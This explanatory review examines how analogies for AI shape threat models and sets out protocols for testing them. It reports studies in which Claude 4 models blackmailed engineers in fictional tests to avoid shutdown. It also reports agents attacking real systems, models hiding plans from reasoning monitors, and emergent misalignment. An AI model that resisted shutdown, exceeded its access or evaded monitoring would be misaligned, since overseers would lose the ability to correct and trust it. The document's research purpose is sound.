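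In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI system with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. A company's email agent, for example, needs to behave well in every situation where it could do serious harm, including those nobody thought to test, but it doesn't need to share human values in every imaginable world.

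### Accidents instead of schemes

Both the villain and the shoggoth want something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how often models fail in a way that suggests any consistent aim. They divided a model's error on repeated attempts at the same task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose an agent should attach 10 records to an email. One agent always attaches 14, so it has a squared error of 16, all from bias. Another attaches 6 half the time and 14 the other half, so its average is correct and its squared error is also 16, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

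The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

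Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the data for the latter trend were noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to their number, as statistical theory predicts. That helps with exam questions, but not with actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

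The measure can make a character that appears only occasionally look like random failure. Suppose each answer that the model trained on fish recipes gives to the fishing-trip question is scored 1 if it is misaligned and 0 if not. With a misalignment rate of 8.7 per cent, the bias² is 0.087², or about 0.008, and the variance is about 0.079. Variance therefore makes up more than 90 per cent of the error, even though the bad answers came from training that had a consistent theme. Researchers also have to read the failures to see what they have in common.

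Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. They chose tasks on which training had probably rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, increasingly capable models will pursue it consistently, and bias will then make up most of the error. They therefore think their results make research on reward hacking more important.

### Heavy training and a good character

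Pachocki worries about relying on personas for a different reason. He argues that even if a developer gives a model a well-meaning character, training it to achieve very difficult goals can, under enough pressure, teach it motivated reasoning, in which it uses good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. He doesn't name the model, but the description would fit Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems.

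Pachocki offers no experiment that separates this explanation from others, and people also rationalise. Someone who favours the persona selection model could say that training selected a character who rationalises. Such a character should make excuses in many kinds of situation. If the cause is instead pressure to reach hard goals, the excuses should occur mostly where they help the model score well, and should become more common as training under that pressure continues.

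OpenAI's main protection against such reasoning has been to avoid rewarding or penalising what a model writes while it thinks, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. This protection has weakened because models can increasingly manage without written reasoning. They also now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and developers have to supervise some of those messages.

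### What each picture recommends

The pictures recommend different precautions, and for each one a company or laboratory could look for evidence against it.

| Picture | Threat it puts first | Safeguard | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | A narrow lesson gives the Assistant a bad character | Choose training examples for what they imply about the Assistant | Habits spread in ways that don't match the character predicted beforehand |
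| Operating system | The Assistant itself has bad aims | Check the Assistant's aims and look for known traits inside the network | The same aim persists whichever character the model plays |
| Masked shoggoth | A hidden agent drops the act when it can succeed | Limit access, however well the agent behaves | Conduct stays true to character as abilities and opportunities grow |
| Industrial accident | A long task goes wrong unpredictably | Compare several attempts and keep actions reversible | Failures on long tasks repeat in the same direction |
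| Character under pressure | A well-behaved model learns to excuse harm | Monitor reasoning that training has not scored, and repeat safety tests after training on hard goals | Excuses are equally common where they don't raise the score |

Suppose the customer-database agent emails some records to an outside address. The company could restore the agent to the same starting point and run the task thirty times. If the leaks went to a different address each time, with no common theme, they would look like an accident. If they always went to one address, the company could change the agent's instructions so that it played a different character and run the task again. Leaks that continued would be hard to blame on the original character, but they could come from a simple habit and would not prove there was a shoggoth. If the leaks stopped, the company would have reason to examine what its training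 examples implied about the Assistant.

### Why the best picture may change

Today's assistants have had a lot of practice simulating people, and Marks and colleagues give two reasons why post-training might mostly reuse that ability. First, post-training may do more to bring out abilities a model already has than to teach it new ones. Second, adapting an existing persona is probably easier than building a new kind of agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

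The evidence for the first reason is mixed. One study found that language models struggled to learn new kinds of encryption that were rare in their pre-training data, but another found that small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human character, since networks that began with random settings have learned to play chess and Go better than people without seeing any human games.

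More reinforcement learning gives models more opportunity to learn aims that don't come from a persona. This seems most likely where no human character offers a suitable way to behave, such as when running hundreds of factories at once. But each generation of assistants adds to the text from which the next learns what an assistant is like, which may keep the character recognisable. Marks and colleagues report that their persona-based model of assistants did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they describe this as an impression rather than a measurement.

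A laboratory could test whether the persona rule becomes less accurate with more reinforcement learning by saving copies of a model at several stages of that training. Researchers would write down which traits the rule predicts before fine-tuning each copy on the same narrow examples. If the predictions were less accurate at later stages, safeguards based on the Assistant's character would deserve less trust in models with that much training.

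## How can an analogy distort a threat model?

A company that pictures its agent as a villain will write a different threat model from one that pictures an accident-prone machine. Either picture may fit some experiments and still lead the company to misjudge how likely a harm is, assume motives the agent doesn't have, choose a safeguard that won't work, or miss a hazard altogether. These errors affect different parts of the threat model, so no single check will catch them all. Stories about AI may even change how AI systems behave, because developers train models on them.

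### Choosing the comparison that suits the conclusion

Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, once compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young but could maul its owners as an adult, however well they raised it. Critics of such comparisons ask why she didn't choose a golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy and which also has a mind unlike ours. The chimpanzee illustrates that a good upbringing might not be enough, but it gives no reason to think that failure is likely. Someone could use the retriever to suggest that failure is unlikely.

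Suppose people raise ten kinds of animal by hand, and three of them often injure their owners. A writer can alarm readers by citing one of the three or reassure them by citing one of the other seven. The writer could still find an alarming example if only one kind were dangerous, so readers who know that an example was picked for its effect learn almost nothing from it about how common dangerous animals are.

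The critics accept analogies that explain an unfamiliar idea or convey how someone pictures the future, but they object when people treat these analogies as arguments. An analogy can also supply a case for estimating a base rate, which is how often something happens across comparable cases. The critics think this could be a real argument, but only after someone has looked for all the relevant cases, including the reassuring ones. They make the same complaint about selective examples when people cite human evolution as a model of AI training, because those people could have cited learning within a lifetime instead.

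These critics expect developers to shape AI systems deliberately for roles that people now fill, and expect the systems to share many of our concepts and become our assistants, colleagues and friends. They offer this picture as an illustration and describe it as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Their opponents reply that the picture is reassuring largely because it resembles a child growing up in a community. Readers who had first imagined an incomprehensible intelligence that had learned from countless examples of manipulation would be alarmed that the same system would befriend millions of people.

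Extrapolating a trend also means assuming that future systems will resemble present ones in the ways that matter. It is a near analogy with today's models as the source, and it needs the same kind of support as any other analogy. Some defenders of distant analogies think today's models are the more dangerous source, because people may assume that familiar patterns will continue, whereas calling AI "alien" at least makes clear that they don't know what to expect. This is only partly true, because many people who hear "alien" expect something quite specific, a film monster bent on conquest.

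Other defenders of analogy say we should ask whether a particular comparison holds, not rank the sources that comparisons come from. Physicists compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and irrelevant differences, such as the fact that nobody can tie a parcel with a field, don't weaken the comparison. This is good advice for a conversation, but a threat model also has to include an estimate of how likely a harm is, and a selectively chosen source can distort that estimate even if every comparison made with it is accurate.

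One remedy is to pair any analogy used to support a probability with a plausible one that points the other way, then say which feature of the AI system decides between them. For example, a model might be compared to a dog or to a chimpanzee. People bred dogs over many generations to be safe companions, but chimpanzees are wild animals. Researchers can therefore investigate how strongly the model's training has selected against harmful behaviour, and in which situations.

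The second analogy must be one that informed opponents would accept. In the conversation about the chimpanzee, Cotra and her interviewer also considered the view that AI is a tool like Google Maps. She pointed out that people design Google Maps by deciding what it should do and writing the code, but developers don't make AI systems that way. This is a good reason to reject the comparison, but few well-informed optimists rely on it, so rejecting it does little to support the chimpanzee analogy.

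### Features that nobody meant to borrow

People can also carry over features of a source without meaning to. In 1981, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students how the United States should respond to an imaginary crisis in which a large dictatorship threatened a small democracy. The essential facts were the same, but some incidental details differed. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials gave their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, the refugees fled in small boats, and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War.

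Students who read the version with details that recalled the Second World War recommended stronger intervention. Yet the two groups gave similar answers when asked how closely the crisis resembled each war. The names and boxcars were irrelevant to whether intervention would work, and the students apparently didn't realise these details had influenced them.

The best-known experiments on metaphor seemed to show something similar, but the result has been less reliable. In 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city, which described crime as either a beast or a virus. Those who read the beast version recommended policing and punishment more often, while those who read the virus version put more emphasis on social reform. Most people said that the crime statistics had influenced them, and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.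 Even in these experiments, the effect was limited. The Institute for Law & AI notes in its survey that most people favoured law-and-order measures with either metaphor, and the virus metaphor only reduced that majority.

Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the study in 2014 with four experiments. They added a version of the report without a metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked for people's opinions beforehand. Whether the report described crime as a beast or a virus made no difference. Reading any version made people more favourable to enforcement, a change the original study could not have detected. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted, and reported new experiments in which the metaphors still had an effect. These studies suggest that a single metaphor sometimes has a small influence on people's recommendations, so using the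 word "shoggoth" once is unlikely to make a threat model go wrong.

A picture that people hold for years might have more influence, though this is harder to test. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed 11,790 metaphors for AI that Americans gave between May 2023 and August 2024. They found 20 common types, including tools, brains and thieves, and measured how warm, competent and humanlike each metaphor made AI seem. Over the period, the metaphors became 34 per cent more humanlike and 41 per cent warmer. The three measures and the type of metaphor together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI.

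This matters for security because people may give more access to a system they trust. But the survey can't show whether calling AI a friend makes people trust it, or whether people who already trust AI are more likely to call it a friend.

Ordinary grammar can also suggest a humanlike mind. Freire and colleagues give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where the verb "says" presents ChatGPT as a speaker. Readers may then expect from ChatGPT what they would expect from a person telling them something. Experts use such language too, so a team that includes one can still be misled by it.

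An analogy is most likely to distort the part of a threat model that explains what causes harm. Suppose a security team writes that the customer-database agent "hid a failed transfer from its supervisor". The word "hid" implies that the agent registered the failure and acted to stop anyone finding out. The log may show only that the transfer failed and that the agent's summary left it out. A colleague can check for this distortion by rewriting each causal claim as a list of inputs, actions and records, then looking for evidence of anything the list leaves out. If the log also shows that the agent deleted an error message, the team has some reason to keep "hid".

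### Borrowing a remedy along with the problem

An analogy often brings with it a solution from the original domain, which may not work for AI. Security researchers often publish software flaws so that the software's makers can fix them, and some people argue by analogy that AI researchers should publish work that others could misuse. The Institute for Law & AI points out that disclosure has traditionally favoured defenders in software, but that the weaknesses AI exploits may be social ones, which are much harder to patch. A software update can't fix people's susceptibility to a convincing imitation of a relative's voice, for instance.

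Treating AI as a product can distort a threat model because product-safety rules may not cover risks that arise while a developer is still building the system. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a security evaluation, so a threat model that began when a customer received the product would have missed the incident.

The nuclear analogy has probably inspired the most ambitious borrowing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many discuss an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Most of these also stress how different AI is from nuclear technology. Inspectors would find it harder to track rapidly changing software than uranium. Private companies have a much larger role in AI than they had in early nuclear research, and governments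 don't agree about AI's dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

Some researchers therefore borrow the more general principle of controlling a scarce physical input. Advanced computer chips would take the place of uranium, since few companies can make them. But unlike uranium, chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. And once a developer releases a model's parameters, other people can copy them and run the model without the chips that trained it. According to Hatz, such a release has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

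Hatz argues that critics who list such differences overlook much of the analogy's value. It gives researchers precise terms for discussing deterrence and arms races. It makes radical proposals respectable, because statesmen once seriously considered international control of atomic energy. Researchers can also draw warnings from it. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international organisation, but the Soviet Union rejected it, on one account because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Researchers conclude that rival countries would also reject an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead. Hatz says none of these uses requires the two cases to be as similar as copying an institution would.

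This is convincing for vocabulary and proposals, which only have to be worth considering. It is less convincing for warnings, because the failure of the Baruch Plan is relevant to AI only if the same cause is present again. Hatz also reports that there has been only one nuclear age and that we cannot know what would have happened under a different policy.

Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, despite its strict security. Toby Ord concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would probably be too close behind for them to have much time. This warning has a clearer basis than some other historical warnings, because AI companies also employ people who could pass on secrets. But the Manhattan Project's history doesn't show how quickly a rival could use an AI company's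 secrets.

To check a borrowed safeguard, a team should write down how it works in the source and look for a step that fails in the target. Nuclear inspectors, for example, compare what a plant should contain with what it does contain:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 88 kg, then 2 kg is missing. This calculation can detect theft because a thief who takes uranium leaves less behind. But if an AI agent emails 10,000 customer records to an outsider, all of the records are still in the database, so the same calculation gives zero. The company must instead log which records the agent reads and what it sends.

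### Hazards with no counterpart in the source

Someone who considers a safeguard closely may notice that records, unlike uranium, can be copied. It is harder to notice a hazard that the analogy's source domain never brings to mind, and missing it leaves a gap in the list of ways harm could happen. For example, comparing a model to an employee would not bring to mind that two trained versions of a model can be merged into one.

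Suppose a company has one agent that looks up any customer record on request but can't send email, and another that emails anyone who asks but can't see the records. Each is reasonably safe. If the company merges them and gives the new agent both sets of permissions, it may look up a record for a stranger and send it. The merged agent might also lose a habit of refusing that only one of the originals had learned. Both originals may have passed safety tests that didn't cover this combination.

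Comparing AI systems to aliens might lead people to build a threat model around a decisive first encounter and overlook gradual dependence. Aliens would presumably arrive with their own technology and could survive without us, and people would probably try to limit contact to a few official channels. AI systems run on human infrastructure, and people already deal with them through millions of devices. A company could come to rely on a faulty agent that it can't switch off because none of its staff remember how to do the work.

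A team that has listed what the agent does can find such gaps by asking its engineers to list what they or an intruder could do to the agent, then checking whether each action has a counterpart in the analogy's source domain.

| What someone can do to the agent | Counterpart for an employee | Hazard to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two trained versions | None | Habits that were safe separately cause a leak together |
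| Restore last month's version | None | A fault that the company had corrected comes back |
| Replace the model overnight | A new hire takes over the job | The new model keeps permissions that the old one earned |
| Copy the parameters to another computer | None | A thief runs the agent without the company's filters |

Experience with employees is least likely to help with the rows that have no counterpart. Another source may fill some of these gaps. For instance, people who work with software know that restoring an old version of a program can bring back old faults. But adding more sources can't replace the engineers' list, because several familiar things may all lack the same feature.

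### When stories about AI enter the training data

Writing about earthquakes has no effect on them, but language models learn from text that includes novels, news reports and research papers about dangerous AI. A model trained to be an AI assistant might draw on those descriptions to work out how an AI behaves. If so, warnings about AI could help cause the behavior they describe, a possibility researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

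Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced most discussion of AI with other text. They gave a third model extra documents about AI systems that behave badly, which made up about 1 per cent of its training text. A fourth received a similar amount about AI systems that behave well, often after considering a harmful option.

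The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. The extra documents covered the topics of some scenarios but not others. The table gives the share of harmful choices before any post-training.

| Text about AI in pre-training | Topics in the extra documents | Other topics |
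|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The models made fewer harmful choices when a filter removed documents about AI from their pre-training data, which suggests that ordinary discussion of AI does some harm. But the filter removed about 9 per cent of the documents, including neutral ones, so frightening stories may not be the whole explanation. Adding more bad examples increased harmful choices by only 6 percentage points on the topics they covered and not at all on other topics. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the models that scored 45 and 51 per cent showed hardly any preference. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to topics the documents didn't cover.

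After post-training, when given an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on extra good examples. The model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. But the harm lasted in some versions that received the bad examples only towards the end of pre-training, so timing may matter.

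The researchers tested small models on multiple-choice questions, could do only one training run for each condition, and left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use to improve reasoning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on adding similar documents between pre-training and post-training, describes mixed evidence about whether the documents' effects last. In one study the benefits survived reinforcement learning, but in another they tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning.

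In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the question in larger models, asking why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training, mostly conversations, had not prepared them to use tools in such situations. They hypothesize that the models treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and followed patterns learned in pre-training for how an AI behaves in one. In a related test about sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the hypothesis, since safety training had shaped the character called Claude.

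The researchers then trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, along with stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that such documents can help, but it doesn't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. To test the cause more directly, they would have had to retrain the model without the stories about AI behaving badly. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their ethical dilemmas also greatly reduced misbehaviour in similar tests.

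Press reports made the explanation seem more certain. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* quoted Anthropic attributing the behaviour primarily to internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Silicon Canals (2026) reported that science fiction was a proven cause, then withdrew the claim in a correction on 3 October.

None of this is a strong reason to stop publishing threat models. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, removing text about AI helped much less than adding accounts of AI systems that face a temptation and resist it. But they think filtering may be worthwhile for some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching.

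Training on stories makes it harder to identify the cause of harm. An agent that blackmails an engineer may have worked out that it can't finish its task if someone switches it off, or it may be continuing a familiar kind of story. Writers about AI risk predicted blackmail and similar behaviour for the first reason, but a model trained on their writing could behave the same way by imitating it. The prediction would then come true even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. The two causes also call for different safeguards, since training on better stories might correct the imitation but not the agent's reasoning about being switched off.

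A team could separate the effect of the story from that of the incentive by varying each independently. In one version of a test, the customer-database agent would learn from an emotional email that a ruthless manager plans to replace it tonight. In another, it would learn this from a dull maintenance schedule. The team would then repeat both versions with the replacement set for after the agent's task ends, so that preventing it would not help the agent finish the task. The story is the more likely cause if the agent misbehaves mainly when the email is dramatic, and the incentive is more likely if it misbehaves mainly when replacement would interrupt the task. The team should write its own scenarios and keep them private, because a model may already have read about a published test.

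## How can we test whether an analogy improves predictions?

A security team learns about its agent by varying an email and a replacement date. To find out whether an analogy improves forecasts, researchers also have to compare the predictions of people who use it with those of people who don't. None of the experiments described so far did this. The closest direct evidence comes from outside AI, where people forecast how strikes, takeovers and other disputes would end.

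### Forecasting disputes from similar cases

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure in which experts must look for several analogies but do not make the final forecast. In a longer working paper of the same name, Green and Armstrong (2004) explain that without a method, people probably find one analogy that supports their forecast and stop looking. For example, American officials relied on a comparison with Milford Haven in Britain when they approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Two researchers pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

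The procedure has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, ideally at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
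5. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast by a fixed rule. In this study, the outcome of the highest-rated analogy became the forecast.

One expert compared a hostile bid for a telephone company with a bank takeover (rated 8 for similarity), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover best matched the outcome in which the bidder succeeds at about its original price, so that outcome was the forecast.

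Green and Armstrong used eight real disputes, disguised so that few experts would recognise them. The structured method beat unaided judgement on seven of the eight and was right 46 per cent of the time overall. Its accuracy varied greatly with the number of analogies.

| Source of the forecast | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the outcomes | – | 28% |
| Unaided experts | 106 | 32% |
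| Structured method, one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Structured method, two or more analogies | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, and direct experience of the closest one | 23 | 60% |

Direct experience means that the expert, or someone close to them, was involved in the earlier dispute. Forecasts based on analogies from direct experience were right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for analogies experts knew only second-hand. A long career in conflict management didn't make forecasts more accurate. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in a related study, confident forecasts were right 28 per cent of the time and unconfident ones 41 per cent.

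In 22 cases, an expert's own forecast contradicted the analogies they had just described. Only 25 per cent of these forecasts were right, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

We should be cautious about these figures. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, and people who can recall two similar disputes may simply know more about disputes. They also counted 44 forecasts as unaided because the experts were asked for analogies but could think of none. If we count those forecasts under the analogy method, its accuracy falls to about 42 per cent. Four other reasonable rules for combining the analogies gave 39 or 40 per cent, although Green and Armstrong had chosen their rule before testing it.

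Two later studies used a simpler version, in which the experts made the final forecast themselves. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) compared experts' forecasts for two government schemes, including what share of students would accept a laptop subsidy. Twenty experts used their own judgement and twenty used analogies. The analogy group's errors were 8.4 per cent smaller on average, but it did better on only three of the five questions. Experts in that group recalled about one analogy each, which may be why the gain was small.

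In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami had business students forecast the results of a disguised space mission. Everyone answered two of the three questions correctly. On the third, which had five possible answers, 22.64 per cent were right unaided and 27.27 per cent were right when they used analogies two days later. Those percentages match 12 students out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the percentage may have risen only because fewer students answered the second time.

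Both later studies found a much larger benefit when people discussed their analogies in a group, whereas Green and Armstrong found no benefit from collaboration. But Nikolopoulos and colleagues had only one such group, made up of five highly expert people. The reduction in that group's errors is 54.4 per cent in the manuscript but 40.6 per cent in the published abstract (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015).

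Structured analogies probably improve predictions a little, and more when people know several similar cases well. The expert who compared a takeover with other takeovers was using near analogies, so the results give us no reason to expect the same benefit from comparing an AI agent with an ant colony.

### Counting similar cases

A forecaster who uses several cases can go further and take a base rate from a reference class, which is a set of past cases chosen by a stated rule. Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023) quotes Kahneman on how he came to the idea. He was helping to write a school curriculum, and his colleagues expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. He asked how similar projects had gone of an experienced member of the team, who said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven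 years. Kahneman admits that he ignored the answer, and the project took eight years.

Kahneman's team was optimistic because it thought only about its own plans. The reference class corrected this because, unlike a single well-chosen analogy, it included failures as well as successes. But *Multitudinous outside views* points out that deciding which cases belong in the class depends on the forecaster's existing idea of similarity. The right class was obvious in Kahneman's case, but it seldom is for AI systems.

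Suppose thirty companies have each given an agent access to customer records, and three of the agents leaked data within a year. The base rate is 10 per cent. But all three leaks came from the twelve agents that could send email, so the rate is 25 per cent for agents with email and zero for the rest. We could narrow the class again to agents with email at banks, and continue until it contained one agent or none.

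The narrower classes need to do better on new agents, whose results played no part in setting the rates. On the thirty agents used to set those rates, forecasting 10 per cent for every agent gives a Brier score of 0.090, while forecasting 25 per cent and zero gives a better score of 0.075. But dividing past cases in any way, even by the day of the week on which the agents were installed, can only improve this score or leave it unchanged.

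Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. A company with thousands of agents could therefore learn which reference classes predict well, but a government worried about one unprecedented system could not.

### Asking researchers before they know the result

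Even without a suitable base rate, we can check whether experts expected a result. The team that discovered emergent misalignment did this before announcing that training a model on insecure code had made it misbehave widely. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, is quoted in *On emergent misalignment* as saying that they gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Those researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the models' praise of Hitler and hostility to human beings. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a later project on the same effect, calls their surprise evidence of an alarming gap in our understanding.

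Once the results were public, many people said they were obvious. One commenter wrote that the effect didn't surprise him because it was already clear that a chatbot's character comes from the characters in its pre-training text. That is close to the persona selection model, and he may well have believed it beforehand. But the researchers in the survey could have used the same idea and were still surprised. Another commenter had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. This was correct, but it deserves only a little credit because so many different results would have confirmed it.

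The survey's design is worth copying, because people who don't know which results are real can't adjust their answers to fit them. Its main limitation is that researchers rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities. If a researcher calls a result "very surprising", we can't tell whether they would have given it a 20 per cent chance or a 1 per cent chance, and we can't calculate a Brier score. Knowing how surprising the same researchers found the false results would also help, because if they rated everything on the list as surprising, we could learn little about emergent misalignment from their ratings.

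### How predictable AI experiments are

An analogy can improve forecasts only if the results are partly predictable and forecasters aren't already predicting them as well as possible. Recent studies suggest that forecasts could improve, though the studies mostly concern how well a system performs rather than whether it misbehaves.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared how well language models and 25 specialists in language processing could predict which of two research ideas had worked better, using 45 pairs of ideas. Each human prediction combined the judgements of five specialists, who together spent more than 45 minutes on it. The study also tested its forecasting system on unpublished projects, whose results could not have been in its training data.

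*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested five leading language models on how changes to a machine learning program would affect its score, and compared their predictions with 269 measured results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82 per cent of the time. It was worse at predicting the size of the change. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that a straight line relating predictions to results accounted for about half of the variation. All five models underestimated large effects. When the score moved by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted a change of about 1.2.

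The models' accuracy depended heavily on the task. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for changes to a program that classifies toxic comments, but 0.39 for changes to one that identifies dog breeds. Testing an analogy on a single kind of experiment could therefore give a misleading result. Bansal and colleagues had no human forecasters to compare with the models.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) did make that comparison. People and GPT-4o received the same packets of evidence about 100 advances related to AI, and people were better at judging whether an advance would happen, how, and when. GPT-4o is much older than the models that Bansal and colleagues tested, so this is poor evidence about current AI. The result does show that people can benefit from a briefing that contains only facts.

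Training the same system twice can give different results because training involves random choices. *TasteVal* (2026) estimated this variation by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each, and found enough of it that even a perfect forecaster would have made some errors. A test of an analogy also needs repeated runs, because otherwise random variation in training may be mistaken for poor forecasting.

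### Why a fitted analogy proves little

People often defend an analogy by showing how well it fits something that has already happened. Suppose the customer-database agent leaks some records. Someone who favours the employee comparison can say that insiders with valid passwords have always been a danger. If the agent had leaked nothing, the same person could say that most employees are honest. The comparison would have fitted either result, so the leak gives us no reason to trust it more.

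Having many analogies to choose from makes this worse. The survey of AI metaphors mentioned at the start collected 55. If each one gave yes-or-no predictions no better than a coin toss, about 27 would fit any single incident, and on average one or two would fit five incidents in a row. A writer looking back could choose one of these and present its record as perfect.

A known result is more useful when two explanations of it lead to different predictions about something new. Emergent misalignment fits both the idea that bad examples give an assistant a bad character and the idea that any unusual, narrow training can disturb a model. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that explains misalignment in human terms, tried to separate the two by training models on odd but harmless preferences. It found that 5.9 per cent of coherent answers (54 of 918) were misaligned after training on unusual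 aesthetic tastes, and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological tastes. Kaczér and colleagues had reported 4.0 per cent after training on deliberately misaligned code.

These results count against the simplest version of the character explanation, in which only malicious examples do damage. They aren't decisive, because the figure for misaligned code comes from a separate experiment, and the network may associate a liking for scatology with unpleasant people. Still, the critique shows that we can learn more from a known result by finding a case where the favoured explanation could fail.

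### A protocol for testing an analogy

A fair test compares predictions from people who used the analogy with predictions from people who didn't, all written before the results existed.

1. **Write the mapping.** The earlier table comparing an employee with an agent shows the form it can take.
2. **List the disanalogies.** For each one, say which predictions it rules out. An agent has no livelihood to lose, for example, so the employee comparison should not lead anyone to predict that a threat of dismissal will reduce its breaches.
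3. **Derive the predictions.** Give each one a result that would count as yes and a result that would count as no. "The agent will behave like a careless employee" won't do. "The agent will mark at least one unsolved request in ten as solved" will.
4. **Lock the predictions.** Store them where nobody can change them unnoticed.
5. **Assign forecasters at random to three briefings.** One contains the facts about the agent and the analogy, another the same facts and a rival analogy, and the third only the facts. The briefings should be about equally long.
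6. **Collect a probability for each question.** Forecasters should work alone and skip any experiment they recognise.
7. **Run the experiments, then score the forecasts.** Repeat each experiment several times and publish every score, including those of analogies that failed.

Researchers already do parts of this. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) reports an experiment on groups of AI agents in which the researchers predicted that the group's behaviour would change at a value of 0.435, give or take 0.03. Before another experiment, they tabulated what each of three hypotheses predicted. They saved these predictions in files with a timestamp and a cryptographic hash, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the file. The files stayed in the project's own repository, but an independent registry would give outsiders better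 evidence that nobody had replaced them.

The test includes a rival analogy because any vivid comparison might improve predictions, perhaps by making forecasters think harder. Suppose people who read about employees predict better than those who read only the facts, but no better than those who read about an old email program. Then the benefit can't come from anything specific to employees.

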